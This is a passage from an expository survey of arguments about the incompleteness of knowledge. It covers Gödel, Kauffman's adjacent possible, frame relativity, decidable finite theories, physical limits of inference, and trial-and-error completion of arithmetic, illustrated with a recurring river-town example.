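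The later paper replies to a similar objection by arguing that explanation in biology runs from the whole organism to its parts. Hearts exist because they keep animals alive by pumping blood. They also make sounds, and we cannot tell which effect is the heart's function without considering the animal's survival. Being able to explain hearts once they exist does not mean that biologists could have foreseen them.

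Much of this dispute is about whether words for functions are definable. If "swim bladder" could be defined in terms of particles, however long the definition, it would be like "passable" in the river town, and any question using it could already be stated in a theory of particles. If it cannot be defined that way, it is a new word even for someone who knows where every particle is. But nobody reasons about towns or fish from a theory of every particle, so "cable car" is a new term either way for a traveller whose vocabulary is "road", "bridge" and "ferry".

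Van der Merwe (2023), in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, grants Kauffman's premises and asks what else Kauffman must believe. The adjacent possible is Kauffman's term for what could come into existence next, given what exists now. Once there are lungfish, for example, it includes the swim bladder. Kauffman regards these possibilities as real features of the world, not just of our models.

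According to van der Merwe, this commits Kauffman to three metaphysical positions. The first is scientific realism, here the view that the functions biologists describe exist independently of our minds. Other philosophers have defended this view in ways he could borrow. The other two are that wholes can cause their parts to exist and that nature contains purposes. Kauffman and Philip Clayton tried to say when purposes arise by listing five physical conditions, but the fifth is "choice and action", which already involves purpose.

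The last is modal realism, the view that unrealised possibilities are real. If they are real, something should determine which ones there are. The laws of nature cannot, because Kauffman says that life develops independently of them. Our intuitions cannot either, since minds are products of evolution and Kauffman denies that anyone can foresee what is possible. If nothing determines the range, cannibal zombies are as good a candidate for a real possibility as swim bladders. Van der Merwe doubts that the theory can solve this problem without a major overhaul.

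These are serious problems for Kauffman's account of what the world is made of, but they don't affect the more modest claim that people cannot state in advance all the words they will need. Van der Merwe notes that Kauffman would have to give up his radical conclusions about nature if he retreated to this claim. But the modest claim is enough to explain why people's theories are incomplete.

### Three kinds of novelty

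Whether something counts as new depends on what we could already describe. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) make this precise in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* by distinguishing a model from a meta-model. A model describes a particular system, such as the species in a lake. A meta-model supplies the concepts for building models, much as a map's key explains its symbols. They then define three kinds of novelty.

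| Kind | What has to change | Examples from biology and economics | An example in the river town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | only the value of something already in the model | a finch's beak grows; a price rises | the ferry stops running |
| Innovation | the model, which gains an item of a familiar type | a new species; a new product | a cable car opens |
| Emergence | the meta-model, which gains a new concept | single cells form an animal; people found the first company | the ferry charges a fare |

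The fare counts as emergence because the town's language can express only yes-or-no facts. A new letter is enough for the cable car, but the language would need numbers to describe amounts of money.

The same event can count as different kinds of change in different models. A species dying out is variation if the modeller sets its population to zero, and innovation if the modeller deletes the species from the model. Emergence happens only once for each concept. The first company requires a new concept, but the second is another instance of that concept.

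Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. They doubt that any finite system can do this forever, because each new level of organisation uses up many things from the level below. If it takes 1,000 things to make one thing at the next level, a universe of 10⁸⁰ particles has room for 26 levels above the particles. They therefore call a system "effectively open-ended" if it is still large enough for innovation or emergence to occur.

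Devereaux and Koppl borrow this classification but reserve the term "open-ended" for emergence, because only emergence forces people to change the theory behind their models. Their formal definition is looser because it requires only new predicates, and a cable car can supply one.

### The standard picture of knowledge

The two economists apply these ideas to what people know. They criticize the model of knowledge that economists normally use, which takes its form from the work of Robert Aumann and Dov Samet. Devereaux and Koppl also worked with Kauffman on *Creative evolution in economics* (2024), which bases an account of economic change on the adjacent possible.

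In that model, a state of the world is the set of all sentences true in it, like a row in the river town's table. A person's knowledge sorts the states into groups. Two states belong to the same group if the person knows exactly the same sentences in both, and so cannot tell them apart.

Suppose two travellers know the town's two axioms, "R or B" and "if B then F", which leave four possible states. One traveller sees only the road, and the other sees only the ferry. If the road is closed, the first traveller can deduce that the bridge is open and the ferry is running. The second traveller sees the ferry running, but the ferry runs in three of the four states, so this traveller does not know whether the road is open.

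The model also covers what people know about each other. Each traveller knows how the other's states are grouped, so the traveller at the ferry knows that the one at the road knows whether the road is open. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In this example, only what follows from the two axioms is common knowledge.

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge, then those two probabilities are equal.

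In the standard picture, as Devereaux and Koppl describe it, people can put every concept that matters to their decisions into one complete list of states. This list is the only and final universe, everyone has the complete and correct theory of it, and common knowledge is possible.

The logic behind the picture also includes a rule that people who don't know something know that they don't know it. This is plausible for someone who wonders whether the road is open, but much less so for someone who lacks the words to ask the question. A traveller who has never heard of cable cars doesn't know whether one is running, and doesn't know that there is anything to find out.

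### An observer inside a changing world

In the alternative model, each observer has a personal vocabulary of predicates and a theory written in it. The states this theory covers make up the observer's known-world. The observer also has a decision procedure, δ, which assigns each sentence 1 for true or 0 for false. It must satisfy δ(A) + δ(not A) = 1, so δ counts exactly one of A and "not A" as true. For a traveller who has checked the road, the bridge and the ferry, δ assigns 1 to the sentences that are true in the one remaining state and 0 to the rest.

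Devereaux and Koppl assume that observers believe their theories to be consistent and complete, in order to show that their results do not depend on people being irrational. In their model, an observer "knows" a sentence if they have decided it with their current theory, so they can know something that is false, which the standard model doesn't allow.

Time in the model advances one step whenever an observer changes theory, so a step might last a day or a century. If P(t) is the observer's vocabulary at step t, the process is open-ended when P(t+1) always contains at least one predicate that is not in P(t).

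A change of this sort can break a theory in two ways. First, the old theory may become inconsistent with what the observer now finds. Suppose the river town opens a cable car and, since people now have another way out, closes both the road and the bridge. This contradicts the axiom "R or B", so the traveller has to give it up and revise whatever depended on it.

Or the theory may stay consistent but become incomplete, as happens if the cable car opens and nothing else changes. The traveller then only has to extend it.

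### How much a new word opens

We can calculate the size of this second kind of gap. In the earlier example, a traveller had settled every fact about the road, the bridge and the ferry, then added the undefined letter C for "the cable car runs". That left two possible states and exactly half of all sentences open.

The same reasoning works for k new words. If they are independent of the old words and of each other, 2ᵏ states remain possible. Each sentence is true or false in each state, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ patterns of true and false, all equally common among the sentences. The theory settles a sentence only if the sentence is true in all of these states or false in all of them. Those are two of the patterns, so the settled share is 2 divided by 2 to the power 2ᵏ, or 2 to the power (1 − 2ᵏ).

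| New independent words | States left | Share of sentences settled | Observations needed to settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | all | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/128 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1/32,768 | 4 |

The formula does not include the number of old facts, so someone who had settled a thousand facts about the town would see the same fall as someone who had settled three.

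A predicate that applies to many things has a larger effect. If the town has five districts, adding the predicate "has a cable-car stop" creates a separate question for each district. This has the same effect as adding five new letters, so the settled share drops to about one in two billion.

New words leave less undecided when they are not independent. Suppose the cable car is the only way to reach a lookout. The words "the cable car runs" and "the lookout has visitors" then come with an axiom that there are visitors only if the cable car runs. This leaves three possible states instead of four, so the theory settles a quarter of the sentences instead of an eighth. If the town announced that the cable car runs exactly when the ferry does not, the traveller could deduce that the cable car isn't running, and the new word would leave nothing undecided.

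The traveller's 256 old sentences are all still settled. Every open sentence depends on at least one new word, and one observation per new word is enough to settle them all, so these fractions make the problem look worse than it is.

So how complete the theory stays depends on how fast new words arrive. If one arrives at each step and the traveller checks it before the next, the theory is complete again by the end of every step. If two arrive at each step and the traveller can check only one, then after three steps three words are unsettled and the settled share is 1/128. The definition of an open-ended process guarantees that there will always be another new word, but not that any particular question will stay open for long.

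### What the model implies about knowledge

Devereaux and Koppl conclude that no observer inside an open-ended world has a complete theory of it. A theory may settle everything in the observer's known-world, but later steps will bring sentences with predicates the observer does not yet have, and the current decision procedure assigns those sentences no value.

They also conclude that revision does not in general converge on the full theory, which would cover everything for all time. The next theory contains a predicate that the present one lacks, so the observer cannot derive it from the present one and therefore, they argue, cannot infer a path of revisions that leads to the full theory. They compare this with Alan Turing's attempt in 1939 to get around Gödel's theorem with a sequence of ever stronger logics. Turing found that the process could not be made wholly mechanical and that some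 steps would always need intuition. However, an observer who cannot deduce a path in advance might still follow one, and whether the model's proofs rule this out is a separate question.

They also conjecture, with a sketch of a proof, that vocabularies drift apart because different people come across different new things. Suppose one traveller has ridden the cable car and another has never heard of it. The first knows that it runs, but the second knows neither this nor its negation, because neither is a sentence in the second traveller's language, so the fact cannot be common knowledge between them.

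Common knowledge therefore fails in general, though not necessarily about everything. The two travellers can still share knowledge about the road, the bridge and the ferry, because they both have words for them.

Without common knowledge, Aumann's theorem does not apply, and people can agree to disagree. If the road, the bridge and the ferry all close, one traveller will say that people can still leave town and the other will deny it. Each may know the other's answer and have no reason, within their own theory, to change their mind. A short conversation about cable cars would end this disagreement. In a large economy, new things appear constantly, so people need a regular way to share what they learn. Devereaux and Koppl think this need is one reason for institutions such as markets and legal standards. They also argue that people can find truths by nonlogical search, for example by following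 their sense of beauty.

Knowledge in such a world is also non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all its possible states. Economists use the second kind of average when they calculate expected utility, weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An observer cannot do this if some of the outcomes involve predicates that the observer lacks. Kauffman and Roli raised the same objection to probabilities in evolution, and here it applies to a person making a decision.

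### Frame relativity

The authors call their overall result "frame relativity", the claim that only an agent outside an open-ended system could have a complete and correct theory of it. An observer's frame consists of the known-world and the theory and model the observer uses to understand it. Observers inside the system can change frames, but every frame leaves something out.

The paper illustrates this with a tick and a tiger. The tick waits on a blade of grass and drops when it smells butyric acid, which indicates that a mammal is near. It can feed on a tiger, and the tiger can scratch at it, without either knowing what the other is. None of the events in the tick's world appear in the tiger's, though we would say that they live in the same world. Devereaux and Koppl suggest that different people, and the same person at different times, also live in different worlds in this sense.

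The model assumes that there is a full theory and that sentences about the world are true or false whether or not anyone can state them, so truth is not relative to the observer's frame. The frame affects only which truths an observer can express and prove. In physics, people in different frames of reference can convert each other's measurements with a formula, but here no such formula exists in general. If it did, each person's words would be definable in the other's vocabulary, and neither would have anything new to learn from the other's words.

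Frame relativity limits prediction. Historians can divide the past into periods according to when people's theories changed. To do the same for the future, a forecaster would have to know which new concepts people will adopt, and when. Devereaux and Koppl infer that experts will sometimes fail however well they reason, even when they all agree. They think faster computers and better AI will not change this, because the limit does not come from a shortage of data or computing power.

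But some forecasts about a changing world don't need the missing words. An official who has never heard of cable cars could still correctly predict how many people will leave the river town next year, but not how many of them will leave by cable car.

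## The view that in a finite world the gap is ignorance or lack of time

Some writers accept Gödel's theorem but think it has little to do with the questions that ordinary agents fail to answer. In their view, an agent in a finite world fails because it lacks information, memory or time.

### A complete theory of a finite universe

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) starts from a physicist's estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and so has at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁰ possible states. If we also limit the length of an agent's history and round off probabilities, there are only finitely many possible environments, histories and agents, and finitely many predicates that could apply to them. Hibbard concludes that for any fixed limit on the size of the environment, the theory of these environments, histories and agents is consistent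 and complete. It is also decidable, which means that an algorithm can tell whether the theory proves any given sentence.

The algorithm removes the words "every" and "some". Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Results wrap around, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 1. A claim about every number becomes three claims joined by "and", and a claim about some number becomes three joined by "or". The sentence "every number is the square of some number" therefore turns into nine equations. The squares of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1, so no number has 2 as its square, and the theory refutes the sentence.

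This arithmetic has both addition and multiplication, but Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Under the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, every number has a next one, different numbers have different next ones, and 0 does not come after any number, so there must be infinitely many numbers. This arithmetic does not satisfy the axiom about 0, because 0 comes after 2.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied artificial agents that build a successor only after proving that doing so will achieve their goal. Because of Gödel's second theorem and a related result, each successor has to use a weaker theory than its builder. Hibbard replies that agents whose goals concern a finite environment can avoid this problem by reasoning with a theory of finitely many things.

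His count of predicates is also relevant to the argument from new vocabulary. If the universe has finitely many states, a new word for a property of those states can only pick out one of finitely many sets of them. This supports Bugbee's objection to Kauffman, though no traveller reasons from a description of every state.

Hibbard's complete theory covers what is possible, but an agent also needs to know what is actual. In the river town, we can prove by counting that the ferry runs in three of the four states the axioms allow, but this does not settle whether it is running today. Similarly, Hibbard's theory settles how each possible environment would respond to each possible agent, but not which environment the agent lives in. Hibbard thinks that inaccurate models of the environment, limited memory and limited speed are the more serious problems.

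His algorithm is also far too slow for a theory of the whole universe. A claim about every state of the universe would expand into as many as 2 to the power 10¹²⁰ claims, more than the universe has room to store. Hibbard suggests using equations and procedures as shorthand for these lists, but admits that an agent may still have no practical way to decide every sentence. So a complete theory can exist even though no agent could work out all its consequences.

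### Complete theories of infinite subjects

Some theories are complete even though they describe infinitely many things. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory of the whole numbers with addition alone is complete. His theory can express multiplication by a fixed number, since 3x is short for x + x + x, but not multiplication of two unknowns.

Suppose the ferry company sells tickets in books of three and books of five. The clerk wants to know whether every group of eight or more people can buy exactly one ticket per person. In Presburger's language, the question is whether every n of at least 8 equals 3x + 5y for some numbers x and y. The theory proves that it does, although the sentence covers infinitely many group sizes.

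Presburger's procedure also removes "every" and "some", but it does so by finding an equivalent condition, because it cannot list cases. "There is an x such that x + x = y" becomes "y is even", and "some number lies strictly between 3 and y" becomes "y is greater than 4". Once all such phrases are gone, ordinary calculation settles the sentence. But the language is too weak to define the prime numbers or the squares.

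Alfred Tarski found a procedure of this kind for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. For example, it replaces "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" with "b² − 4c is at least 0". It also settles questions in Euclidean geometry, because coordinates turn points into pairs of numbers and circles into equations. If the town wants a cable-car station within two kilometres of the ferry and three kilometres of the bridge, Tarski's procedure can determine whether any site meets both conditions.

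This theory can be complete even though the real numbers include the whole numbers, because its language has no way to pick out the whole numbers. Once Tarski's procedure has removed "every" and "some", a condition on a single number x consists of polynomial equations and inequalities. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it equals zero at only finitely many points, so the condition holds on a finite number of separate points and unbroken stretches of the number line. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no such condition holds for exactly the whole numbers.

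Adding the sine function changes this. Its wave crosses zero infinitely often at equal intervals, so we can use it to define the whole numbers, and Gödel's theorem then applies. A scientific theory of lengths and areas can therefore be complete, but a theory of a wave that repeats forever may not be.

Gödel's theorem applies when we can translate basic arithmetic into a theory, but being able to translate the theory into arithmetic is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can translate a simple theory of ancestors into arithmetic, though this does not mean that ancestors are numbers. The translation also does not make the theory incomplete.

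### Misuses of the theorem

The logician Torkel Franzén wrote a 2005 book about the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem. In *Incompleteness Everywhere*, he traces some of the confusion to words such as "complete", "consistent" and "system", which have technical meanings in logic and looser ones elsewhere, so it is not surprising that people have seen applications of the theorem in many other fields. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the river town's bylaws, for example, because they have no formal language or fixed rules of proof, even if someone might call them incomplete for not mentioning cable cars.

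Raatikainen (2005) criticises several stronger claims in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. The physicist Paul Davies suggested that mystical insight may be the only way past the limits Gödel found, and Michael Guillen wrote that we can accept an unprovable truth only as an article of faith. Both treat undecidable sentences as unprovable by any means, although other theories can prove them.

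Raatikainen also rejects Chaitin's view that theories are incomplete because undecidable sentences contain more information than the axioms. A very complicated theory can leave a very simple sentence undecided. In the river town, a thousand detailed axioms about the ferry's engine would not settle whether the road is open.

A Gödel sentence is true only if its theory is consistent. Raatikainen gives the example of a logical system that the philosopher W. V. Quine published in 1940, together with a proof of Gödel's theorem for it. Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence was false, and the system could prove it, along with every other sentence.

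Even if these criticisms are right, Gödel's theorem can have some consequences outside mathematics. Raatikainen discusses an argument by Quine and Joseph Ullian against the traditional idea that every truth follows by self-evident steps from observation and self-evident truths. They argue that Gödel's theorem makes this idea implausible even for truths about whole numbers. Their argument counts against a general theory of knowledge, but it does not show that people will need an undecidable sentence for a practical task such as finding a way out of town.

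### Finite worlds of unknown size

Hibbard's argument requires a fixed limit on the size of the world. Knowing only that the world is finite is not enough, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in a 1950 paper that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a collection of things with relations between them, such as a set of docks and the ferry routes that join them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem holds even if the language's only predicates relate two things, like "x sends a ferry to y".

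Some sentences are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. Suppose each dock sends a ferry to exactly one dock, and no two docks send ferries to the same dock. If there are finitely many docks, every dock receives a ferry, because there are as many destinations as docks. But if there are infinitely many docks, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each can send its ferry to the next, and dock 0 receives none. The ordinary rules of logic prove only what holds in all structures that fit the assumptions, so they cannot prove from these two assumptions that every dock receives a ferry.

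Trakhtenbrot's theorem follows from the halting problem. We can lay out the run of a program as a table with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. For any program, we can write a sentence stating that the first row is the program's starting position, that each later row follows from the one before, and that the program has stopped by the last row. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the program never stops. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

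No program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. So if a mechanical theory proves only such sentences, it cannot prove all of them. This argument does not require the theory to have axioms about numbers, though it depends on the halting problem, as one proof of Gödel's theorem does.

The theorem does not contradict Hibbard. If an agent knows that its world contains at most a million things, an algorithm can in principle check every structure up to that size. But the agent needs the limit as an axiom, because no algorithm can calculate from a sentence how large a structure might be needed to make it true. Any overestimate will do. Hibbard's book, for example, allows for 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years, more than the 10¹²⁰ in his earlier paper.

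### Questions that take too long

Even when an algorithm can answer every question of some kind, it may need more time than any physical agent has. A variant of the halting argument proves this using questions of the form "Does program p, given its own text, answer 'no' within 2ⁿ steps?", where n is the length of p in bits. An algorithm can answer each one by running p for 2ⁿ steps.

Suppose a program D answers all these questions correctly, and let n be its length. One of the questions is about D itself. If D answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps, the correct answer is "yes". If it answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, the correct answer is "no". Since D always answers correctly, it must take more than 2ⁿ steps on this question.

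We can make longer copies of D by adding instructions that they never carry out. D has to be right about these copies too, so the same argument applies to them. So for every length n at least as great as D's own, D takes more than 2ⁿ steps on some question about a program of length n.

If D is 10,000 bits long, it needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 3,011 digits, for a question about a program that fits on one page. At the rate assumed earlier for making proteins, all the particles in the universe would have carried out only about 10¹⁴⁰ steps by now. A longer program could store the answers to shorter questions, but it would meet the same limit at its own length. The argument relies on no unproved conjecture about which problems are hard and needs no theory of arithmetic.

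Some complete theories with practical uses are also slow to decide. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that, for any procedure that decides Presburger's theory and any sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 1/100, a sentence of 1,000 symbols could take more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. This bound describes the worst case, and many sentences, including the one about ferry tickets, take far fewer steps.

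A sentence is not undecidable in a theory just because an agent runs out of time, since a proof or refutation still exists. But the agent is in much the same position as if neither existed. It knows "A or not A" but cannot find out which is true.

The standard economic model of knowledge does not allow for this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the example of someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the result. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the model implies that the agent knows both primes, even without a computer. Wolpert calls this absurd and proposes a definition of knowledge based on the ability to answer questions correctly. Under his definition, an agent can know A and know that A implies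 B without knowing B.

### Too little memory

An agent's memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible contents, but n independent yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. If n is greater than b, at least two combinations must leave the memory with the same contents. The agent will give the same answers in both cases, so it cannot answer every question correctly in both.

Suppose a traveller has two bits of memory and wants to remember three independent facts about the road, the bridge and the ferry. There are eight combinations of facts but only four possible memory contents. The traveller could record the facts about the road and the bridge and always guess that the ferry runs, which gets all three right in four of the eight combinations. No other method does better, because each memory content leads to one set of answers, which is entirely correct for only one combination. In general, an agent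 with b bits of memory can get n such facts all right in at most 2ᵇ of the 2ⁿ combinations. If its memory is ten bits short, that is at most one combination in 1,024.

A short memory can still be useful. With one bit, the traveller can record whether "yes" or "no" is the correct answer to most of the three questions, and later give that answer to all of them. This gets all three right in two of the eight combinations and two right in the other six, for an average of 2.25. Recording only the state of the road and guessing the other two answers gives an average of 2.

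The town's axioms save even more memory. They leave only four possible states, so two bits are enough to record all three facts exactly. The traveller must also remember the axioms, but can use them every day. The counting argument therefore applies to independent facts, and a good theory reduces their number.

Hibbard accepts that finite memory makes an agent's knowledge incomplete even without Gödel's theorems, since the agent can prove only finitely many statements. That observation alone is weak, because infinitely many sentences can be rewordings of the same 256, as in the river town. The counting argument is stronger because it concerns independent facts. It requires neither arithmetic nor any assumption about rules of proof.

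### Observers who are part of what they describe

An agent can extend its memory with notebooks and computers, but these are also part of the world. Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

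This is because whatever an observer has measured must show up in the observer's own state. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, by the theorem, two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to an observer whose own part is the same in both. At least one such pair exists whenever the system includes something besides the observer.

Suppose the observer is a notebook with a single entry, either "the ferry runs" or "the ferry is idle", and the whole system is the notebook and the ferry. This system has four states, because either entry can occur whether the ferry is running or idle. Each entry is true in one state and false in another, so the notebook can correctly record what the ferry is doing, but its entry alone cannot show that it is correct. A second notebook could check the first, but it would then be part of a larger system, and its own accuracy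 would be in doubt.

Breuer's theorem requires that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If a law of nature guaranteed that the entry always matched the ferry, only two states would be possible, and the entry would be enough to distinguish them. The theorem does not require arithmetic, a limit on computing power or a finite world. Two states can agree about the observer and differ elsewhere even if there are infinitely many states.

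Wolpert proved a different limit, on answering questions correctly. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device by two features of its physical state, its setup and its conclusion. The setup includes the question the device receives, and the conclusion is "yes" or "no". A device infers a fact if, for each possible value of that fact, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the fact has that value. The definition covers observation, prediction and memory.

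Wolpert's later paper gives an example with three possible histories, which we can adapt to a machine that forecasts the ferry.

| History | Question to the machine | Machine's answer | What the ferry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will the ferry run? | yes | it runs |
| b | Will the ferry be idle? | no | it runs |
| c | Will the ferry run? | no | it stays idle |

The machine answers both questions correctly in every history where it receives them, so under this definition it infers whether the ferry will run. The definition is broad, because even an answer that is right by accident counts.

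Even so, every device fails to infer something. Suppose the ferryman will run the ferry tomorrow only if the machine answers "no" today. If someone asks the machine whether the ferry will run, "yes" will keep the ferry idle and "no" will make it run, so either answer is wrong. The machine can correctly answer whether the ferry will be idle, but inference requires correct answers to both questions.

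The same problem arises without an uncooperative ferryman. In a deterministic universe, each state in which the machine is answering "yes" leads to a particular state at noon. Suppose the machine is asked whether the universe will be outside the set of those noon states. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside, so the machine is wrong however powerful it is. Wolpert points out that this is true even if the programmer puts the correct answer into the program. A group of machines that share the work does no better, because the theorem applies to the group as a single device.

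A second theorem is that two devices whose setups are independent of each other cannot both infer each other's conclusions. Suppose Bob must say whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice must say whether Bob is answering "no". If both are correct and Bob answers "yes", then Alice is answering "yes", which means Bob is answering "no". If both are correct and Bob answers "no", then Alice is answering "no", which means Bob is answering "yes". Therefore, at most one device in any group of independent devices can infer all the others.

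Like Breuer's theorem, these results hold in a finite world and need no theory of arithmetic. Wolpert adds that the devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves, although his proofs extend the liar paradox, in which a sentence denies its own truth.

Wolpert also proved that for every fact with at least two possible values, some possible device infers it, so these theorems do not show that any fact is hidden from everyone. He notes, too, that we often care only about a particular set of facts. The ferryman can read the machine's answer and know at once whether the ferry will run. The machine can also answer correctly if asked again later, since the ferry's schedule depends only on the machine's first answer.

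## The view that revision can close the gap in the long run

An agent can add axioms to its theory and withdraw those that turn out to be wrong. Logicians have studied whether an agent who keeps doing this could eventually answer every question that a fixed theory leaves open. Such an agent reaches correct answers that no mechanical theory can prove, but it often cannot tell when it has reached them.

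### Strengthening a theory again and again

A consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but anyone who trusts the theory can add its consistency as a new axiom. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, asked whether repeating such steps without end would solve every problem at some stage. The series can start with Peano arithmetic, with each new theory adding the consistency of the one before. Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and combines their axioms into one theory. Stage ω + 1 adds the consistency of that theory, and the series continues from there.

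For any program p that never stops, some series of this kind proves "p never stops" by stage ω + 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains how this works and shows that a single step is enough. A program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while running p, and if p ever stops, it adds "0 = 1" to the list. Since p never stops, the list contains only the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic proves that if p stops, the listed theory is inconsistent. So if we add the axiom that the listed theory is consistent, we can prove that p never stops.

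An agent who trusts Peano arithmetic has no reason yet to trust this axiom. The agent would first have to know that "0 = 1" will never appear on the list, which requires already knowing that p never stops. If p does stop, the same recipe produces an inconsistent theory. The outside knowledge enters through the choice of how to describe the axioms. *Truth and Turing* therefore calls the theorem's apparent insight into mathematical knowledge illusory.

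No single series that a program can generate works for every p. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that such a series would give us a consistent mechanical theory that proves every true "never stops" sentence, which is impossible.

Turing also hoped to prove true sentences such as "the lamp flashes infinitely often", which means that after every moment there is a later one when the lamp flashes. His method cannot prove all of them. Even with axioms somewhat stronger than consistency, everything the series prove follows from Peano arithmetic and the true "never stops" sentences, and some true "infinitely often" sentences do not follow from these.

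In 1962 Solomon Feferman succeeded by adding a stronger axiom at each step: for every number, if the theory proves that the number has a certain property, then the number has it. For every true sentence of arithmetic, some series of theories built this way proves it.

Pakhomov and colleagues calculated how many steps this takes. Every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", where a computer can check the rest for any particular numbers, has a proof within ω + 1 steps along a suitable path, however hard it is to prove by other means. They regard this as a negative result because it means the number of steps does not measure a sentence's strength.

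Recognising a suitable path is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. Some endless paths yield every truth of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), none of them can be defined even by a formula that begins "there is a set of numbers such that" and continues in the language of arithmetic.

### Guesses that settle

An agent can do better on halting questions by guessing and revising the guess. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold published studies of this idea in 1965. Suppose again that a computer at the ferry landing lights a lamp if its program stops. The agent says "it never stops" while the lamp is dark and changes to "it stops" if the lamp lights. If the program stops, the agent changes its verdict once and is right from then on; otherwise it is right from the start.

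A procedure settles a question in the limit if it changes its verdict at most finitely often and ends with the right one. It gives no signal when it has reached its final verdict. If a program could calculate, for every p, a time after which the verdict on p would not change, the agent could solve the halting problem by waiting until then and reading the verdict.

Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, argues that we should still count such methods as ways of knowing. Mathematicians already rely on one when they search for a proof, since the search can revise its answer once, from "not a theorem" to "theorem". One could reply that a mathematician who finds a proof knows the search is over, while someone watching a dark lamp does not.

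The same approach works for the busy beaver numbers. To estimate BB(6), an agent can run all the six-state machines side by side and report the longest run among those that have stopped. The estimate never falls, and it stops changing once it reaches BB(6).

Revision cannot settle, even in the limit, whether an arbitrary program flashes a lamp infinitely often. Suppose a procedure could settle this in the limit for every program run on its own text. Then a program D could take the text of any program p, run the procedure on p in rounds, and flash the lamp in each round where the current verdict is "only finitely often". Suppose D is run on its own text. If the verdict settles on "only finitely often", D flashes the lamp in every later round. If it settles on "infinitely often", D stops flashing the lamp. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

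### Completing arithmetic by trial and error

The agent can apply this kind of guessing to a whole theory. The standard procedure for completing a theory adds each sentence in turn, or its negation if the sentence would cause a contradiction. No program can carry out this procedure for Peano arithmetic, because a search for a contradiction may run forever. But the agent can assume each sentence is consistent until it finds a contradiction, then switch to the negation and reconsider the later sentences.

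Changing a verdict reopens later ones but not earlier ones, so the first n verdicts behave like the digits of a binary counter that only counts upwards. Together they change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is at most 1,023 times for the first ten sentences. Every verdict therefore eventually stops changing. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the final verdicts form a consistent and complete theory that contains it. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no program can list the final axioms.

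A theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, build one by putting "Peano arithmetic is consistent" first on the list of sentences to consider. The procedure accepts this sentence and keeps the theory consistent at every later step. Peano arithmetic can prove that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the procedure keeps the theory consistent. The completed theory includes both the first sentence and this conditional, so it proves its own consistency. Kaså (2017), in *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, considers how theories that change over time bear on the debate about whether minds are machines and can know that they are consistent.

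### Dialectical systems

In the 1970s the logician Roberto Magari proposed a more general model of trial and error called a dialectical system. It consists of a list of proposals, a rule for drawing consequences from them and a symbol for contradiction. At each stage the system accepts the next proposal unless it has derived a contradiction. If it has, it drops the first proposal at which the contradiction appears and tries all the later ones again.

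Suppose the river town's two axioms, "R or B" and "if B then F", are part of the rule for drawing consequences. The system first accepts the proposal that the ferry is idle. It then drops the proposal that the bridge is open, because the ferry runs whenever the bridge is open. Finally, it accepts the proposal that the road is open. If the proposals had come in the reverse order, the system would have kept the open road and the open bridge and dropped the idle ferry. Both outcomes are consistent, and the procedure doesn't check either one against the town.

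Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and error mathematics*, compare this model with two others that can revise proposals.

| System | Response to a contradiction | Response to a lesser problem |
|---|---|---|
| dialectical | drops the proposal | has none |
| q-dialectical | drops the proposal | replaces it with a revised version |
| p-dialectical | replaces it with a revised version | has none |

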